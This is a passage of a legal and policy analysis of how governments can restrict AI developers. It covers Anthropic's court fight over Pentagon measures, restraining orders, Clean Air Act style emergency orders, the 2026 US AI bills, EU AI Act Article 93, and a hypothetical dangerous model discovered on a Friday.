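Lin left the exact terms of relief to a separate order, but said Anthropic would get a declaration that the measures were unlawful, cancellation of the Hegseth Directive and the Section 3252 designation, and a permanent injunction.

The government asked Lin to send the designation back for correction and leave it in force meanwhile, as the D.C. Circuit had done with Hesai's listing. She refused because the errors in Hesai's case were only procedural, while the law did not allow Anthropic's designation at all. Courts sometimes leave an unlawful decision in place to avoid serious disruption. The Ninth Circuit once did so for a power plant because cancelling its approval could have caused blackouts. But Lin's preliminary injunction had blocked the measures against Anthropic for five months, and the government could not identify any harm from that.

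The government also argued that Lin could not both cancel the measures and forbid them. She answered that cancelling the Department's two decisions would not affect the Presidential Directive or stop agencies from obeying it again. She also refused a seven-day pause. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the next day that the government was expected to appeal.

The judgment left several things untouched:

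- The Section 4713 exclusion remained in force.
- Agencies that had done nothing in response to the directive won judgment in their favour.
- The injunction does not reach the Federal Housing Finance Agency when it acts as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big mortgage companies it controls. A statute limits court orders against it in that role, and Anthropic did not contest the point.

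Anthropic had therefore won almost every claim in California and still could not sell to the customer with which the dispute began.

### How long it took, and what it cost

| Measure | Date | Interim ruling | Final ruling in that court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential and Hegseth Directives | 27 February | Blocked after 27 days | Unlawful, after 181 days |
| Section 3252 designation | 3 March | Blocked after 23 days | Unlawful, after 177 days |
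| Section 4713 exclusion | 3 March | Stay refused after 36 days | Upheld after 206 days |
| Export letter | 12 June | None | None; Commerce lifted it after 18 days |

These cases moved quickly by the standards of federal courts. The D.C. Circuit agreed to expedite Anthropic's case, heard argument 71 days after the petition, and then asked for two more rounds of briefs. Hesai waited about two and a half years from its first listing to its appeal ruling. Courts can act much faster when a measure looks plainly unconstitutional. In March 2025, a judge in Washington blocked most of the President's order against the law firm Perkins Coie six days after he signed it, and struck the order down 57 days after the signing.

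A supplier's loss depends mostly on whether an interim ruling blocks the exclusion. Suppose a company sells $100,000 of services a day to the Department and its contractors. If a judge blocks the exclusion after 27 days, the company loses $2.7 million. If it waits 206 days for a final ruling, it loses $20.6 million, and it can't recover the money from the government even if it wins.

Some losses also continue after a company wins in court. The Department had given its staff 180 days from early March to remove Claude from its systems, and that period ended about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the judges had ruled for Anthropic, the Department could have bought Claude again but would not have been required to. Contractors that had spent the summer rebuilding their software around a rival's model would have had little reason to switch back.

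Interim protection may not be available under Section 4713. The government suggested to the D.C. Circuit that § 1327 gives the court no power to grant a stay. The court did not need to decide that question in April because it refused a stay anyway. If the government is right, a supplier excluded under the urgent procedure would have to wait for the final ruling, however weak the case against it.

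## Court orders and legislation compared with administrative measures

Officials could have asked a judge for an order or Congress for a law instead of restricting Anthropic themselves. A judge would have wanted evidence and a legal claim, and officials would have had to persuade Congress to act.

### What the government has to show a judge

The quickest court order is a temporary restraining order. A federal judge can grant one before hearing from the company only if a sworn statement gives specific facts clearly showing that immediate and irreparable harm would happen before the company could respond. The government's lawyers must also explain in writing how they tried to notify the company, or why they should not have to. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it by the same period for good cause, or for longer if the company agrees.

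To restrict the company beyond that, the government needs a preliminary injunction, and the company can oppose it with its own evidence. The government faces the same test that Anthropic faced in March, which includes showing that it will probably win the case. The Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) that a possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. Agencies ordinarily have to meet the same test as anyone else. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Court refused to relax the test for the federal labour board, which wanted a court to reinstate dismissed workers at a Memphis coffee shop.

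The government also needs a legal claim, because a judge can't find that it will probably win without one. Showing danger is not enough. In 1979 the Justice Department sued Philadelphia over police brutality, and an appeals court dismissed the case because no statute authorised the Attorney General to bring it. Congress passed such a statute in 1994.

An older case, *In re Debs* (1895), helps the government. The Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a railway strike, largely because the strike blocked the mail and interstate trade. Government lawyers could argue that a model capable of shutting down power stations threatens interstate trade at least as much. But a modern judge would probably hesitate to regulate AI on the basis of such an old case about a strike.

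No federal statute imposes a general ban on companies releasing dangerous models. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complaining that "No federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong". Commerce intervened with its June letter to Anthropic, but its authority to do so was far from clear.

The closest existing power may be the Federal Trade Commission's authority to ask a judge to stop an unfair business practice. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Selling a model with a known security hole might qualify. But in security cases, the commission has mostly used this power against companies that left their own customers' data exposed, and the victims of a hacker who uses a model may have no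 connection with its developer.

### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb article

In two well-known cases, the government went to court to stop the release of information it called dangerous. In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The government sued two days after the first article and got a temporary restraining order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case together with a similar one against the *Washington Post* and ruled 6–3 for the newspapers on 30 June, 15 days after the first order.

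The Court's short opinion in *New York Times v. United States* held only that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying a restraint before publication. The justices gave their reasons in separate opinions. Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Thurgood Marshall objected that Congress had twice declined to give the executive this kind of power, so the courts should not grant it. William Brennan thought even the temporary orders were unconstitutional, because the government had argued only that publication might cause harm.

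The government did better in 1979, when it won a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive*. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had put together from unclassified sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes enormous resources, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster.

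Warren treated the case differently from the Pentagon Papers case partly because the Papers were historical and Morland's article was technical. He gave more weight to the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts the communication of nuclear weapons data and lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a violation. The government had no such statute in the Pentagon Papers case. The Act covers nuclear weapons data even if a private person works it out independently.

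The injunction lasted about six months. A newspaper in Madison then published a letter with much of the same information. The order could no longer keep that information secret, and the government dropped its case. The magazine printed the article that autumn, and it is hard to say whether the article helped anyone build a bomb. No appeals court reviewed Warren's decision.

These cases suggest that a judge would take the release of dangerous technical information more seriously than the release of embarrassing information, especially if Congress had already addressed the danger. If a chatbot began giving out hydrogen bomb designs, the government could sue under the Atomic Energy Act. To sue over a chatbot that writes code to attack hospitals, it would need another statute. A court might also treat a model as more like a machine than an article. The government would then not have to meet the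 heavy burden for restraints on speech, but it would still need legal grounds to sue.

The lesson of the Madison letter also applies to AI models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone at once. If it has published the weights, a judge or an agency can order it to stop distributing copies but can't retrieve those that people have already downloaded, however quickly the order comes.

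### The November 2026 lawsuit against AI developers

Private groups can also ask for an injunction. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

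California's unfair competition law is broad, which avoids one problem federal lawyers would have. But a private plaintiff has to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. An organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it spent its own resources responding to the practice, as the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The nonprofits also have to persuade a judge to make a decision that normally belongs to a legislature. California judges can decline to apply this law when doing so would require them to set complex economic policy, and an order to stop developing a whole technology seems very likely to require that.

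The executives' warnings help show that the fear is reasonable, but they are weaker evidence that a particular model will soon cause a particular harm. A judge would want that kind of evidence before ordering an emergency halt. A narrower suit over one released model and one demonstrated flaw would have a better chance.

### When Congress names a company

Congress can restrict a company without first proving anything to a judge. In April 2024 it passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business within 270 days. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025, accepting Congress's concern that China could collect data on TikTok's American users. The Court had a much fuller record than a four-page memo, because Congress and the executive branch had studied the company for years.

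The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or company without a trial. Congress can still single out a company to prevent harm, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban on Kaspersky's software in federal agencies for this reason in 2018. A law barring Claude from military systems would probably survive the same challenge. Courts would probably strike down a law barring all business with Anthropic because of its chief executive's opinions as a bill of attainder.

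A statute also depends on the executive to enforce it. President Trump postponed enforcement of the TikTok law on his first day back in office in January 2025, and several more times after that. The officials who now restrict AI companies without Congress could likewise decline to enforce an AI law that Congress passed.

Congress can pass a law within days, though it usually takes much longer. In March 2005 it passed a law about one patient in Florida, Terri Schiavo. The Senate voted on a Sunday, two days after doctors removed her feeding tube. The House voted shortly after midnight, and President Bush signed the bill within the hour. The law only let her parents take their case to federal court, where they lost. Writing a sensible rule for AI models over a weekend would be much harder.

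### The Clean Air Act's 60-day emergency orders

Congress can also write a law in advance that lets an agency act first and then makes it go to court. Section 303 of the Clean Air Act does this for air pollution. It works as follows:

1. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) receives evidence that pollution presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health or welfare, or the environment.
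2. It consults state and local authorities and tries to confirm that its information is accurate.
3. If there is time, it asks a federal judge to stop the pollution.
4. If a lawsuit would not protect people promptly enough, the EPA can issue its own order, which takes effect immediately.
5. The order expires after 60 days unless the EPA has sued by then. If it has, the order lasts another 14 days, or longer if the judge agrees.

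The EPA never has to sue, but if it doesn't, the factory can reopen. By contrast, the June letter to Anthropic would have stayed in force if Commerce had done nothing.

The EPA has used both court orders and administrative orders to curb pollution. In November 1971, still weather trapped heavy pollution over Birmingham, Alabama. The law then let the EPA act only by suing, so government lawyers got a federal judge to issue a restraining order in the middle of the night, requiring 23 companies to cut their emissions. In 2021, an oil refinery on St Croix, in the U.S. Virgin Islands, showered nearby homes with oil droplets. On 14 May, the EPA ordered the refinery to stop operating. On 12 July, 59 days later, the government filed suit together with an agreement that kept it shut.

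The Birmingham order shows that a judge can sometimes act as quickly as an agency. The St Croix case shows that a deadline can lead officials either to sue or to reach an agreement and file it in court, where the public can read its terms.

The Clean Air Act's 60-day limit would be too long for AI. Commerce lifted its restrictions on Anthropic after 18 days, so under that limit the department would never have had to go to court. Congress originally let EPA orders last only 24 hours unless the agency sued, and lengthened the period in 1990. A one-week limit would work better for AI models. Officials could stop an attack over the weekend and prepare their evidence, but they could not easily use a long shutdown to bargain for something else.

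An AI statute would also have to replace the wording about pollution with a standard a judge can test. A model's dangerous ability is harder to measure than sulphur dioxide in the air, because the result depends on what testers ask and on whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

### How the 2026 bills would stop a model

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would let the government block an AI model, but none had passed. Any bill that fails to pass by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, and not just the states, has to control a technology so important to national security and foreign relations.

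In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills they take most seriously. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the model | How the government could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | A power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
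| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | By refusing the approval a developer needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the company | By blocking a release, or by an emergency halt |

#### The MONITOR Act

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would "in effect" formalise what the Trump administration already does through its voluntary framework. The Act would still change a developer's legal position considerably. A developer denied a licence would have a formal decision to appeal, which OpenAI did not have in June, but developers would lose the right to release a model first and contest any restriction afterwards. The approval requirement resembles the old encryption rules, so a developer could challenge it as a prior restraint if a court treated a model as speech.

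#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE draft has the clearest emergency power. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), officials could stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger", and companies that break the rules would face civil penalties. The Secretary of Commerce would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would start only after 18 months.

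For about a year and a half, the Secretary could halt models but would not yet have the safety standards and testing system to judge them against. The first emergency orders might therefore somewhat resemble the June letter, with better statutory authority. The sponsors promise due process, and since they are still asking for comments, they could add a short deadline for going to court.

The draft goes well beyond emergencies. It would let the government limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require companies to maintain "meaningful human oversight" of development. An agency could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Under existing law, no judge could order that in response to a newly discovered danger, and officials would have little reason to set such limits quickly.

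#### The FRONTIER Act's definitions

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with four colleagues from both parties, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to Policy Gradients, that version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and some of its rules would have taken precedence over new state laws. Trahan released a revised summary on 19 November, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new bill.

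Much depends on definitions in the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few things, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or help with a weapon that is "not publicly available". The risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending".

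To prove this, officials would only have to show that the risk of a catastrophe already existed, not that one was about to happen. A model that could help someone attack a city's water supply might pose that risk on the day of its release, even if nobody was planning an attack.

Other parts of the bill would help a developer. Lost share value does not count as property damage. The bill also excludes information that is available in much the same form from another source, unless that source is another AI model. In June, Anthropic defended Fable by saying that rival models could find the same flaws. That argument would not fit this exception, but the company could still use it to show that Fable's help was already publicly available.

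The text also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

The regulator would have to write its rules through public notice and comment, which Commerce could skip in June. The July version also set penalties of up to $1 million per day for each violation of its reporting rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

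#### Anthropic's draft

In October, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* puts the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and reports that the Commerce Department would in effect become the only agency able to stop a model.

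Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Whether he is right depends largely on what would happen to existing powers. If Commerce could no longer use an export letter to stop a model, officials would lose a tool that worked within hours. If Commerce could still use one, officials could choose between the letter and the bill, which would give the government a clear legal claim that it currently lacks.

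Anthropic has an obvious interest here, since it had lost two products to such a letter four months earlier. Still, requiring the government to go to court is a normal protection, and judges can act overnight. The draft's threshold is a bigger problem. A model that let criminals shut down a hospital for a week might kill twenty people and cause $200 million in damage. The government would want to block such a model, but apparently could not unless it proved that the toll might be much larger.

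#### Other proposals

Another proposal, Representative Ted Lieu's bipartisan July bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The company would have to build the shutdown mechanism in advance. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, and would also impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

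Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that proposals of this kind assume somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe. That is a fair criticism of a phrase like "serious and immediate danger", but fixed numbers also have drawbacks, as the hospital example shows. Congress could use a general phrase and require officials to name the test the model failed, which would give a judge something specific to check.

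### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has already given an executive body this kind of power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can "request" that the provider of a general-purpose AI model comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requesting that a provider reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The article does not set this condition for a withdrawal, but any request must be "necessary and appropriate".

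The request is effectively an order, because a provider that ignores it, intentionally or through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission doesn't need a judge's approval. Under the Act's timetable, it could begin enforcing these rules in August 2026.

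The provider has more procedural protection than Anthropic had in June. Under rules the Act borrows from EU product safety law, the Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. It can also hold a "structured dialogue" and make the provider's promises binding through a formal decision.

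A company can challenge a Commission measure in the EU's courts within two months. Suing does not suspend the measure, but a judge can, much as in the United States. Unlike section 303, the Act allows a withdrawal to stay in force even if the Commission never goes to court.

The American bills could usefully copy the EU's requirement to hear the company promptly after an urgent order. The rest of Article 93 depends on evaluation staff and on obligations that providers already know about. If Congress copied only the power to withdraw a model, it would give Commerce the same discretion that caused the trouble in June.

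### A dangerous model discovered on a Friday

Suppose a developer in Oregon released a model called Heron a month ago. It runs on the developer's servers and has 20 million users, half of them abroad. At noon on a Friday, a government tester gets Heron to write working code that attacks the control systems of water treatment plants. The tester's method is classified.

An official calls the developer at one o'clock, explains the problem and asks it to act. If the developer believes him, it can block such questions or switch Heron off that afternoon. If it thinks the code would not work on a real plant, it can refuse, and the official has to use another measure.

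The Commerce Department can send an export letter that evening. As with Fable, the developer might have to cut off its American users too, and lawyers could argue for months about whether Heron's answers are exports.

An agency head could use Section 4713's urgent procedure to impose a supply chain exclusion within days. This would remove Heron from the agency's systems and from its contractors' work for the agency. It would not suit this danger, because a criminal could still open an account at home.

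Government lawyers could ask a judge for a restraining order on Friday night, giving her a sworn statement from the tester and showing her the method privately. Heron's developer might join by telephone with its own engineer. If the engineer showed that the plants had fixed the flaw last year, the judge could refuse the order before anyone lost access. But the lawyers would have to identify which law the developer was breaking, and at present they might not have a good answer.

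Under a law like section 303, the agency could order Heron offline on Friday evening and sue afterwards. The same statute would give it a legal claim for the suit.

**The 2026 bills.** Under the SAFE draft, the Secretary of Commerce could halt Heron that night. The MONITOR Act would have required the developer to get approval before release, so testers might have found the flaw a month earlier. If they had missed it, officials would now have to admit they had approved a dangerous model, which might make them slower to act. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would go to a judge and argue that an attack on the plants could kill more than 50 people.

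**Congress.** It could act by Monday if both parties agreed. More likely, it would hold hearings in the spring.

Under Article 93, the Commission could ask the developer to withdraw Heron from the European market, but users in Ohio would still have the model. The Commission could skip the ten working days if it considered the case urgent.

| Route | Earliest effect | Evidence | Notice | Reach | Duration | Court review |
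|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | Hours, if the company agrees | None required | The call itself | What the company accepts | While the company cooperates | Usually none |
| Export letter | On receipt | The department's own view of the risk | None beforehand | Foreign users; perhaps everyone in practice | Until Commerce lifts it | Afterwards, on narrow grounds |
| Urgent Section 4713 exclusion | Days | Joint recommendation and written findings | Can come afterwards | One agency and its contractors' work for it | No limit, but a yearly review | Afterwards, in the D.C. Circuit |
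| Temporary restraining order | Hours or days | Sworn facts and a legal claim | Usually a call beforehand | What the judge orders | 14 days, extendable | Before it takes effect |
| Order like section 303 | On issue | Evidence of imminent and substantial endangerment | None required beforehand | What the emergency requires | 60 days unless the agency sues | Needed if the order is to last |
| Act of Congress | Days at best, usually months | None required | Public debate | What the law covers | Until repeal or expiry | Afterwards, on constitutional grounds |
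| EU Article 93 | Days if urgent, otherwise weeks | Stated grounds | Ten working days, unless urgent | The EU market | Until the Commission ends it | Afterwards, in the EU's courts |

### Whether emergencies justify acting without a judge

The case for letting officials act alone is strongest in the first few hours. Suppose each day offline costs Heron's developer $20 million, and each day online carries a 1 per cent chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected harm of leaving it online is then $100 million a day, five times the cost of switching it off. A mistaken shutdown is also easier to undo than an attack that poisons a water supply. Officials may have learned of the danger from a foreign agent whose name they can't put in a sworn statement, and a judge who has never seen a control system may need days to understand the problem.

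But that calculation depends on the 1 per cent figure, which comes from the official who wants to act. If the true figure were 0.01 per cent, the expected harm would be $1 million a day, and the shutdown would cost twenty times what it saved. When an order takes effect on signature, nobody checks the figure. The official also has little reason to be careful, because people will blame him if he fails to stop an attack, but if he orders an unnecessary shutdown, they will probably never learn that no attack was coming.

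Bad motives make this worse, because an official who resents a company can call its product an emergency, and a company losing $20 million a day will agree to things it would refuse in court. Even well-meant action can leave other developers unsure what to expect. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that the June letter arrived before the government's new classified testing process could have started, which made it harder to predict how officials would use test results.

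Courts can act quickly when they have to, so speed is a weaker reason for bypassing them than officials tend to suggest. The *New York Times* case took 15 days from the first order to the Supreme Court's decision, and the Birmingham judge ruled overnight. An agency that acts alone saves perhaps a day or two. It benefits much more from not having to prove its facts or identify a law that the company has broken.

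The government's only good reason to avoid the courts now is that it has no law to sue under, and Congress could pass one. If a statute let officials ask a judge to stop a dangerous model, they would need to act alone only when even a night's delay was too long. An administrative order that expired after a week would cover those cases. The government would have to bring its evidence to court within that week to extend the restriction, and if a judge found the evidence too weak, the developer would lose at most a week's sales.
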